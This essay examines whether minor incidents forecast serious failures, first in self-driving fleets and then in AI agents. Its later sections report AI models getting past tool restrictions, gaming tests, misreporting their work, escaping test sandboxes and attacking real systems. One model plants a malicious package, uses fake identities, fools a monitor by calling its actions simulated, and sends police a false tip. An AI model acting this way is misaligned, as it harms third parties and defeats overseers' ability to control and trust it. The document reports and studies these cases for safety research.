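On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat at the wheel, but the automated driving system was driving until 0.02 seconds before impact.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, obtained Uber's records of 37 crashes and other incidents that the company's cars had while driving themselves over the previous 18 months. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit the Uber, usually from behind, and in two, a passing pedestrian vandalised a stopped car. In the remaining two, the Uber hit something. One car struck a bent bollard that leaned out of a bicycle lane, and the other hit a parked car after the operator took over and steered to avoid an oncoming vehicle.

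None of the 37 resembles the fault in Tempe, except perhaps the bollard. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber's software sorted every object into one of four classes (vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other") and predicted the object's path from its class and its past positions. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the past positions. It treated an "other" object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way. It also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

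| Seconds before impact | Class assigned to the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
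| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 243 feet away and travelling at 45 mph. It could have stopped in time by braking at 2.7 m/s², about half of what California now counts as hard braking. The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. Stopping in time would then have taken more than 8 m/s², but Uber had limited the system to 7 m/s².

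The software then did nothing for one second. Uber had added this delay, called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. After that second, the car still could not avoid a collision within its braking limit. The system was not designed to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gently. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. Uber's system also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever it was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming ideal sensors, and found that its system would have avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

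The delay was meant to reduce unnecessary hard braking, which is a minor event, but it also held back braking in real emergencies. A count of hard braking would have fallen while the car became more dangerous, much as in the invented example. Uber removed the delay after the crash and reported no increase in false alarms, although by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

The events that shared the crash's mechanism were probably the many times the software reclassified an object and lost its tracking history without consequence. Nobody outside Uber could have counted these, and even Uber's engineers might have taken them for normal operation. The fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. If it had never hit a pedestrian there, we could conclude from the rule of three only that the chance was below about one in 17,000 per trip, with 95% confidence.

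The operator's behaviour gave a clearer warning. An inward-facing camera showed the operator looking down 34% of the time the car was moving, and phone records showed that a television show was streaming. The longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and happened on the same stretch of road, 23 minutes before the crash. If hazards arose at random moments, about one in three would have begun while the operator was looking away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact. As at Texas City, the company already had the most useful evidence. The NTSB found that Uber could have reviewed its operators' behaviour but rarely did, and that removing the second operator from each car had made this lack of oversight worse.

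None of this was in a public count. Investigators asked Arizona officials and learned that the state had collected no safety information from driverless car companies, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. The federal crash reports began three years later. If Arizona had published the 37 incidents, readers would mainly have learned that other drivers often hit Uber's cars from behind.

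### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise had a series of publicly known minor incidents before its serious failure. In August 2023, days after a state commission allowed the company to run a commercial service around the clock, its cars blocked emergency responders, froze at intersections and had a collision with a fire engine. According to the California Assembly, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit at that time, so it negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. Less than two months later, a Cruise car hit a pedestrian, stopped, then moved off again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet.

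In October a car moved when it should have stayed still. Most of the earlier events involved the opposite error, with cars stalling when they should have moved. Both errors concern what a car does once something has gone wrong, but fixing every stall would not necessarily have revealed the October fault.

Stalls could still have a weaker connection to serious failures, because companies whose cars often stall may also be careless in other ways. Badly run mines, similarly, may have both more crushed fingers and more deaths. But complaints about stalls were not limited to Cruise. In January 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority asked the state to reject Waymo's request to expand, citing emergency calls about driverless cars that had blocked lanes, some for minutes and some for hours. It also said the reported failures clustered on certain streets, including the 12% of the city's streets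 that account for more than 68% of its severe and fatal crashes. That overlap could be a warning, or those streets may just have more people around to report a stalled car. The authority thought most stalls went unreported because they happened late at night.

Nobody had a reliable count of stalls. The DMV knew about them only from social media and news reports, and Cruise's disengagement rate, last comparable with Waymo's in 2019, was not a warning sign either. The DMV did act against Cruise before its serious failure, by halving its fleet. That would have halved the chance of a car dragging someone in any given week, but left the risk per mile unchanged.

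### Pony.ai's rounding error

In October 2021, a rounding error shut down the driving system of a Pony.ai car with nobody at the wheel, and the car crashed. The crash was minor but could easily have been serious.

NHTSA attributed the shutdown to a combination of rare errors, and the Assembly's account mentions no earlier warning. With a test driver aboard, the same shutdown would have been listed in a yearly report as a disengagement caused by a technology failure. Test drivers in the early Californian data took over in an average of 0.85 seconds, and this car took up to 2.5 seconds to hit the divider. The chance that the fault would lead to a crash therefore depended heavily on whether anyone was in the driver's seat. A company can't assume that faults that were harmless in supervised testing will stay harmless without a driver.

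The cause was identified from one crash. Pony.ai corrected the code immediately and recalled the three affected vehicles, and NHTSA accepted the remedy. The DMV took away the company's driverless permit, then restored it in 2022 but required a safety driver.

### Flooded roads and closed ramps

Waymo has recalled its software for several faults found before they had caused any known deaths or serious injuries. Such a recall is usually a software update, and the cars can stay in service.

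In May 2026, Waymo reported that its cars might slow down for standing water on a faster road and then drive into it, which NHTSA (2026) warned could cause a loss of control. According to the recall report NHTSA published, the recall covered 3,791 vehicles and software dating back to March 2022. Waymo's crash rate was therefore low during those four years even though its cars had a fault that could be serious in a storm. A fleet's overall record mostly reflects ordinary conditions, so it is weak evidence of how the cars handle rare ones.

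The following month, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. NHTSA said a car could enter a closed section of freeway and keep driving at speed. Waymo restricted its freeway driving while it worked on a fix. This precaution was better targeted than Cruise's decision to halve its fleet, because it removed most of the exposure to the specific hazard.

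The federal crash reports would not include a vehicle driving past a closed ramp without hitting anything. No one can know whether these faults would have killed someone. If the recalls work, no serious event will follow the minor ones in the record, and a statistician might conclude that the minor events had never been a warning.

### Waymo and the school buses

The best-documented case involves school buses, which flash red lights and swing out a stop arm while children get on or off. Texas law requires drivers to stop until the signals end.

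In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how its cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. The cars already had a feature for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the new predictions sometimes caused a car that had stopped for a school bus to register itself as blocking the bus and drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

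Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. The first known case came on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it. On the same day, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a bus and then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off. These may be the same event, although the descriptions differ slightly. A video of the Atlanta car reached the news.

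NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency inferred from this one report that similar incidents were highly likely to have happened before, since Waymo was driving about two million miles a week. This written forecast from a single minor event proved correct. Austin's school district later documented 19 illegal passes, and Atlanta's schools recorded six. But the agency had forecast more minor events, not a serious one.

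Waymo also found the problem by counting. Its engineers identified the cause while investigating an increase in the rate at which its cars passed buses with the stop arm out. Counting succeeded more clearly here than in any of the other cases. The count covered one narrow kind of event and increased soon after a known software change, and engineers could examine each event. Waymo decided on October 30 to send out a fix early and finished installing it on November 17, about two months after the faulty release went into wide use.

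In a letter quoted by Government Technology, Austin's school district described a car that drove past a bus while a student was still in the road, and wrote that Waymo's updates were "clearly not working as intended". Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving during school hours, as the district had requested, and whether it would file a recall. On December 2, a day before the agency sent its formal *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), Waymo's Safety Board decided to conduct a recall. The recall, filed on December 10, covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo reported 12 related citations and no collisions.

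### The passes after the fix

On January 12, 2026, another Waymo passed a school bus in Austin, for a different reason. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop, and there was no crash.

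Waymo's fix could not have prevented this pass, because the fault lay in a person's answer, not in the feature for keeping out of the way. A count of passes doesn't separate these two causes, so an analyst watching only the total might conclude that the fix had failed even if it had fully corrected the fault it was meant to address.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and NHTSA opened it because most of the incidents it had identified came after November 17, 2025, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most incidents could come after the fix even if the rate had fallen, because that period was much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and about 35 school weeks passed between then and the opening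 of the query. If NHTSA counted incidents over the whole period and the weekly rate had not changed, about 80% would have come after the fix. If only just over half did, the weekly rate fell by nearly three-quarters, and the rate per mile fell by more because the fleet was growing.

*NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post by Bot Mutiny based on the agency's filing, reports that NHTSA treats the total number of incidents as confidential, so the exact share that came after the fix is not public. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, which is encouraging about the current software but makes the original fix look worse. If the incidents also stopped in March, those after the fix all happened within about 15 school weeks, and the weekly rate in that period was less than 40% below the rate before the fix.

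The public counts also disagree. Austin's district documented 19 passes, Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, and NHTSA's filing lists eight citations from Austin. Some of the differences may come from definitions, since a pass may not lead to a citation and some passes had other causes. Austin is also better able to detect passes than most cities. Its school district fitted cameras to all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News. A city without cameras could have just as many passes and record almost none.

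It is also unclear how dangerous each pass was. The 25 documented passes in Austin and Atlanta involved no collisions, so by the rule of three the chance of a collision is below about 12% per pass, and it may be thousands of times lower. Waymo and NHTSA both acted without knowing the exact risk, because a car clearly should not drive past children leaving a bus.

### Serious crashes in 2026

The serious crashes of 2026 so far add little evidence, because the ones with published details began with someone else's driving. Besides the Scottsdale and Las Vegas crashes, at least three happened between July and October, all involving Waymo cars and described in Waymo's own reports. In Miami Beach, a car making a U-turn hit a cyclist, and the bicycle flew into a stopped Waymo, according to The Machine Record. In Los Angeles, a driver who had just hit a pedestrian crossed the centre line and struck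 a Waymo, according to *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*. In Atlanta, a speeding car hit an SUV and then a Waymo that had stopped to avoid it, injuring two of the speeding car's passengers, according to The Machine Record.

In the escalation model, crashes like these belong mostly to u, the serious events that no minor event preceded. Waymo could not have forecast a speeding driver in Atlanta from its logs.

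In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica during drop-off hours, causing minor injuries. NHTSA is investigating whether the car drove cautiously enough for the place and time.

### Minor events that led nowhere

People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Waymo's cars repeatedly passed school buses in the autumn, and in January one hit a child outside a school in Santa Monica. If the child had died, many people would have called the bus incidents an obvious warning. But the cars passed the buses because of a feature for keeping out of the way and, at least once, a remote assistant's mistake, and nobody has shown that either was connected to the crash.

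An investigator who starts from a disaster can nearly always find an earlier event that looks like a warning. If each of Uber's 37 earlier incidents had an independent 5% chance of seeming relevant to the Tempe crash by coincidence, the chance that at least one would seem relevant would be 1 − 0.95³⁷, or 85%. Two earlier events look like warnings of the crash, but nothing connects either to the death. One is the incident with the bollard in the bicycle lane, which seems relevant because the woman was pushing a bicycle and the software misjudged an object near the edge of the car's path. The other is a disengagement in the same car, on the same trip, 19 minutes before the crash. The operator took over and switched the system back on ten seconds later.

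A fairer test starts from the minor events and looks forward. Many kinds have happened repeatedly without leading to any serious crash that is publicly known:

- Waymo cars stalled in San Francisco's December 2025 power cut. They eventually finished their trips, and Waymo has since updated how they handle dark signals.
- Activists immobilised cars with traffic cones in 2023.
- Other drivers ran into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times in 18 months.
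- Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses at least 25 times.

These events may still be harmful. A stopped car can delay an ambulance, and a child could step out from behind a bus. The list shows only that a disaster does not usually follow a minor event with an alarming description.

The more common a minor event is in fleets that later have a serious failure, compared with fleets that don't, the more it should raise the estimated risk. Stalls were a problem for both Cruise and Waymo, but only Cruise had a failure like the dragging. If the two companies' cars stalled equally often per mile, stalls were no evidence of which company was more dangerous. If Cruise's cars stalled ten times as often, stalls might have been strong evidence. Nobody can tell which was true without stall counts and mileage for both companies.

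### What the mechanism showed and what the counts showed

In these cases, counts were most useful for showing that something had changed, and only when they covered a narrow type of event. Waymo's engineers found a fault within weeks by using a count of school-bus passes. Uber's total of 37 incidents mostly reflected other people's driving, and complaints about Cruise showed that the company was troubled but didn't reveal the fault that hurt someone.

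Engineers could make more specific forecasts when they understood what caused a fault. Once they knew that a rounding error could shut down Pony.ai's software, they could predict that any car with the same code might fail that way, however often it had happened. They could also test a diagnosis without waiting for another crash. After the Tempe crash, Uber replayed the sensor data through newer software and reported that this version would have recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and begun braking more than four seconds before.

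A diagnosis can also be incomplete, as the January pass in Austin showed. It explains the examined event, but similar events may have other causes. Counting only that type of event after a fix is a useful check, because if the events continue, there is reason to look for another cause.

The most important fault in Uber's software was that its designers had not provided for people crossing a road away from a crosswalk. Finding it did not require a count of minor faults or an earlier incident. A reviewer could have found it by reading the design, and a test with a dummy on a closed track would have revealed it before anyone died.

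| Case | Minor events beforehand | Same mechanism as the serious failure? | In a public count at the time? | Response before the serious failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018: pedestrian killed | 37 crashes and incidents; an operator often looking down | Crashes: no, except possibly one. Operator: yes | No | Uber rarely reviewed its operators' behaviour |
| Cruise, 2023: pedestrian dragged | Stalls, blocked responders, collision with a fire engine | Apparently not | Collisions only; stalls reached the DMV through the media | Cruise halved its fleet |
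| Pony.ai, 2021: hit a divider, no serious harm known | None known | Not applicable | Not applicable | Pony.ai fixed the code after the crash |
| Waymo, 2026: construction zones, no serious harm known | Cars drove past ramp closures | No serious failure to compare | No | Waymo restricted freeway driving and issued a recall |
| Waymo, 2025–26: school buses, no serious harm known | At least 25 illegal passes, with at least two causes | No serious failure to compare | Partly, from school districts; NHTSA's total is confidential | Waymo updated its software and issued a recall; NHTSA is reviewing the fix |

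## Does minor misbehaviour in AI agents predict serious misbehaviour?

Developers of AI agents can find out more easily than robotaxi companies whether a small fault could lead to a serious one. A developer can restart an agent's task from the same point hundreds of times and count how often it goes badly, but nobody can rerun a near miss on a freeway to see how often it would have ended in a crash.

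An agent's misbehaviour is minor if its developer or user did not want it but it caused no serious harm. The agent may work around a restriction. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), by the American company Anthropic, reports that the company's AI model, Claude, has used link-shortening services to get past limits in its tool for fetching web pages. An agent may also game a test, for example by making a program exit before its tests run so that the checking software records a pass, or give a false account of its work. Anthropic describes agents that hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript.

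None of the incidents below is known to have caused harm on the scale of a serious crash. The closest were in 2026, when models under test broke into strangers' computer systems.

A developer who wants to forecast serious misbehaviour from small faults in testing may have to extrapolate to far more activity, to real users and to worse kinds of conduct. The evidence that this works is good for more activity, fair for real users and weak for worse conduct.

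### From a few queries to many

A safety test usually has hundreds or thousands of queries, while a widely used model answers billions a day. By the rule of three, a model that gives no dangerous answers to 1,000 queries could still have a failure rate of up to 0.3%, or three million dangerous answers per billion queries.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn more from a test that detects no misbehaviour. They measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model produces the unwanted behaviour in response. If a model refuses a request for a chlorine gas recipe 9,999 times in 10,000, the request has an elicitation probability of 0.01%. An ordinary test, which asks once, would almost certainly record a refusal.

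The forecast depends on how much worse the worst query gets as more queries arrive. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Using the extreme value theory that traffic researchers apply to near misses, Jones and colleagues assume that for large n

−ln Q(n) = C n^(−k)

C and k are estimated from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies −ln Q by the same factor.

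Suppose, with invented figures, that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.001%, and one in 1,000 has one above 0.01%. Then −ln Q falls from 11.5 to 9.2, which multiplies it by 0.8. Multiplying by 0.8 twice more gives a forecast of 0.28% for the worst query in 100,000. If the one-in-1,000 figure had been 0.018%, the forecast would be 0.78%. Chance in which test queries were sampled could easily make that much difference, since only ten of them determine the curve.

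Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. When they predicted the worst of 90,000 queries from 900, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% over all sample sizes. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those of a simpler statistical model were too low 72% of the time. The average error was about fiftyfold, but most of the large misses must have involved tiny probabilities, because the average absolute error was below two percentage points.

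They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet thousands of background instructions and multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the share of instructions that would lead it to choose the bad option were off by a factor of about 11 on average. The simpler model's forecasts were off by a factor of more than 10,000.

They extrapolated at most a thousandfold, far short of real use, and assumed that later queries would resemble the test queries. That assumption fails when attackers adapt or users find new uses for a model. Choosing an option on a questionnaire is also different from acting on it. Most importantly, the method forecasts only the behaviour it measures. A developer can use it to estimate how often a model with millions of users will explain how to make chlorine gas, but not whether the model will break into a company's database.

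### From tests to real use

OpenAI has tried to remove the difference between test queries and real ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, its researchers use a new model to replay past conversations before releasing it, and count how often it misbehaves. They treat that rate as a forecast and check it against the rate after release, measured the same way. Because the conversations are real, the model has few clues that it is being tested.

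*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports a study of GPT-5.4 in which replays were used to forecast rates of misbehaviour. For kinds of misbehaviour whose real rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the replays predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. A set of deliberately difficult prompts, which is closer to a traditional safety test, was right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 and the worst by about ten. Over all categories, replaying was not clearly better than assuming that the previous model's rate would continue, probably because many rates hardly change between models.

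This is the best evidence that a developer can forecast changes in minor misbehaviour, but it compares forecast and actual counts of the same fairly common events. If a model made no break-ins in 100,000 replayed conversations, the 95% upper bound on its break-in rate would be 3 in 100,000, which would allow 30,000 break-ins a day across a billion daily conversations. An agent's task is also harder to replay than a conversation, because researchers have to simulate the response of every website and program it uses.

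Sheahan (2026), also from OpenAI, argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures appear only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use. Outsiders are less able than OpenAI to study these failures because real conversations are private. OpenAI acknowledges that the most informative evidence is often available only to the companies that built the models.

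### From small faults to broad ones

A small fault may also be a symptom of a more general fault. Betley and colleagues found that further training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated tasks, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduced the effect in the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B by training it on risky financial data. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and the model's score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty reduced the share of misaligned answers, but only to between 21% and 24%. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the damage is broad but affects some test questions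 much more than others. They could partly predict which ones from the model's internal activity before the narrow training.

These experiments show that one cause can produce both a narrow fault and a broad one. They are less helpful to someone who has noticed only the narrow fault, because the researchers chose the training data and so knew the cause. A model that occasionally writes insecure code for some other reason may have no wider problem.

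In a study published in November 2025, Anthropic's researchers came closer to normal conditions by training a model on real coding tasks from Claude's development. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. According to the explainer *Natural Emergent Misalignment*, they first taught the model ways to cheat by adding invented documents about them, which made up 1% of its training text. The model learned to cheat on the tasks. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, it also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, though no one had trained it to. Because the researchers had supplied the cheating methods, the study does not show how often ordinary training would produce this behaviour.

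In September 2026, Anthropic tested the same link by simulating a real attack. OpenAI's models had recently escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data. In Anthropic's simulation, a model could complete its task only by stealing administrator credentials and then attacking the site. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat did this in 38% of runs. None of the company's eight ordinary models did it in any run.

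The ordinary models also bend rules. Anthropic measured this in five models and found that 2% to 4% of training episodes included what it calls biased reasoning, in which the model recognised a constraint and then justified breaking it. In 42% of the flagged episodes, the model argued that the tests would not check. Heavy cheating seems to make severe acts more likely, but nobody knows whether the small amounts found in ordinary models do the same.

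### The break-ins of 2026

The four Anthropic break-ins all happened in capture-the-flag exercises, where a model hacks into a simulated company to find a hidden piece of data. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic found seven runs in which a model got into a real system, and each run involved 10 to 34 hours of work.

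The run by Claude Mythos 5 is the most alarming, and it had the longest series of smaller steps beforehand. The model reached the internet at about its 30th action. By its 69th, it had decided to plant malicious code in PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. It then spent over a thousand actions trying to open an account, which included trying many email providers and looking for a phone number and cryptocurrency to pay for one. At about action 1,400 of 1,881, it published the malicious package. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and Mythos 5 used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. If the actions were evenly spaced over at least ten hours, someone who noticed the first attempt to open an account would have had about seven hours to stop the run before the package was published.

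The smaller steps may also have helped to cause the larger one. An agent's earlier actions stay in the text it works from and can influence what it does next. A robotaxi's stall, by contrast, does not itself make a later crash more likely, though one fault may cause both. Anthropic replayed the run from points near the harmful actions and added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder came immediately before the next action, the model stopped 90% of the time. When three of its own turns separated the reminder from the next action, it stopped 40% of the time, and without a reminder it never stopped.

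Counting the small steps would have been hard. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads transcripts after the event, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model kept writing that everything was a simulation. When Anthropic removed that reasoning and left only the actions, the monitor flagged about half. Whether a minor event gets reported can thus depend on how the model explains it.

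The other runs had fewer warning signs or signs of a different kind. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked its proper target for 1,800 actions without success, then came across a real company with nearly the same name. Within about 25 actions it was downloading the email addresses of the company's users, and it later deleted a user's account. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the task. A fault in the test software prevented it from quitting, and it broke into an unrelated system. Its attempts to quit were the clearest sign of a problem, but a count of misbehaviour would have left them out because quitting was the right thing to do.

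The remaining run involved an unreleased research model, which scanned roughly 9,000 targets before breaking into one company's application, according to Fortune (2026). It stopped when it concluded that the system was real, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped only about 5.5% of the time. Replays let a developer directly measure the probability of escalation, which Davis and colleagues could only estimate for near misses on Interstate 94. However, Anthropic warns that the simulated surroundings may change how the model behaves.

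### What people knew beforehand

The public learned about these events in a very different order from the one in which they happened.

| Event | When it happened | When people found or published it |
|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into an outside system | January 2026 | Found in August 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 sends emails without permission | By February 2026 | Published February 11 |
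| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends police a false tip | July 18 | Found about two months later, published October 9 |
| Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and the research model break into outside systems | Before July 30 | Published July 30, after a review of old transcripts |
| Mythos 5 attacks a software project during a British government test | July | Testers noticed on July 28 |

The emails could not have warned anyone about the break-in, which had already happened in January. The order of publication is misleading because the minor event was reported first. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* described the emails in February as one of several worrying findings about Opus 4.6, while the more severe break-in was not disclosed until September.

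Anthropic had seen milder versions of the same behaviour. Its earlier system cards, the reports it publishes with each model, described Claude Mythos Preview searching a computer for users' credentials and Claude Fable 5 justifying price-fixing in a simulated business. But the company concedes that its pre-release audits gave no warning of anything as severe as the break-ins. Several models had shown mild recklessness, and the known cases would not have shown which ones would attack a real company.

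*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Mythos Preview's system card, reports that Anthropic's monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. That rate is low for a chatbot but not for an agent that works for hours. If the rate were just under 0.01% and each action counted as one completion, about one in six runs as long as Mythos 5's would include a circumvention.

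Anthropic came closest to a missed warning when it chose which version of Mythos 5 to release. It had trained one version with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, and another without them. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers dropping the exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on a broader set of such exercises averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with about 4.1 for the released version. The general tests gave a faint signal at best. The biased-reasoning score would probably have given a clearer one, but Anthropic was not yet using it.

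The training records contained a closer precursor. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts, such as guessing credit card numbers and resetting other people's passwords, on the grounds that the website or application was simulated. This was true in training, and the model gave the same excuse while attacking PyPI. Anthropic has since fixed or removed many of these tasks, mostly because of its routine monitoring, but it had not been tracking biased reasoning closely until it investigated the break-ins.

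People found many other minor events because the severe ones had prompted them to look. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts for its September assessment, and in October it described smaller unintended actions on real websites. Besides the link shorteners, its models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and accessed data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic judged that these actions had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins.

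The sensitive form was a false tip to police about an unsolved murder. Haiku 4.5 had been told to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages, and one of them was a police page about the case. Its instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description. The tip came ten days before the British testers noticed their incident, but it is doubtful as a warning even in hindsight, because it involved a different model and a gap in the instructions. The cases in which models got around a token or a fee are more like the break-ins, because those models met a barrier and looked for a way past it.

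When severe incidents prompt a surge in searching, reports of minor misbehaviour will rise afterwards. On a chart, the minor count will then look like a lagging indicator even if the minor events happened first.

### Comparing models

No dataset yet compares many AI models' rates of minor misbehaviour with their serious incidents, so nobody can run the test that Yorio and Moore ran on mines. The closest substitute is Anthropic's September assessment, which gives several measures for the same models. All of these except rule-bending in training come from simulations that the company built after the break-ins.

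| Claude model | Biased reasoning late in training (share of episodes) | Tried to leave its sandbox | Committed a severely harmful act in a hacking exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 2.6% | 56% | 21% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Not given | 70% | 27% |
| Opus 4.7 | Not given | 48% | 22% |
| Opus 4.8 | Not given | 35% | 39% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.0% | 59% | 82% |
| Sonnet 5 | Not given | 26% | 12% |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 15% | 31% |
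| Mythos 5.1 | 2.5% | 0% | 33% |

A sandbox is an environment that keeps a model away from other systems. Severely harmful acts include breaking into a third party's system, planting a malicious package and deceiving a person.

Across the eight models, the rank correlation between sandbox escapes and severe acts is exactly zero. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because with only eight models a correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 in either direction to be distinguishable from zero. A shortage of serious events would blur a comparison between taxi fleets, but severe acts were common in these models' runs. Mythos 5 committed one in 82% of its runs, and even the best model did so in 12%.

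From Opus 4.6 to Opus 5, the two measures also moved in opposite directions. Attempts to leave the sandbox fell from 56% to 15%, while severe acts rose from 21% to 31%. A developer who tracked only the sandbox attempts would have thought each new Opus was safer than the last. Biased reasoning, the mildest measure, was an even worse predictor. Mythos 5, by far the most dangerous model in the hacking exercise, had the lowest rate of it late in training.

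A narrower count was a somewhat better predictor. Anthropic measured how often models in certain computer-use tasks excused reckless acts by claiming the acts were simulated. Early in Mythos 5's training the rate was 0.65%, at least three times that of any other checkpoint Anthropic measured. By the end of training it had fallen to 0.14%, below the 0.21% for Opus 5, which behaved much better in the hacking exercise. To get a warning from this count, an analyst would have had to know which stage of training to look at.

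Anthropic doubts that its simulations rank the models precisely. An automated auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour, so the percentages are probably higher than they would be in a fixed test. Models also act worse when they conclude that their surroundings are simulated, as they were in these tests.

The July incident in Britain allows a rough check against real events. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some safety filters. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

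AISI then reviewed 122 runs of the same exercise with several models and found unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in ten, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. If those 43 are among the 122, Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21% of its runs and the other models together in about 1%. Mythos 5 was therefore the outlier in both the real incident and Anthropic's simulations, although its real rate was about a quarter of the simulated one and the two tests counted different things.

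This agreement supports using simulated severe acts, but not minor ones, to identify a dangerous model. Anthropic built the simulations only after Mythos 5 had attacked real systems. Newer Claude models have done better in them, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether that reflects better training or better recognition of tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

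Anyone assembling a proper dataset would have to decide whether to count misbehaviour by a model that says it is in a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, give a good reason to count it. In AISI's simulated replications, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, and recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence whatever the model says about simulations in its reasoning.

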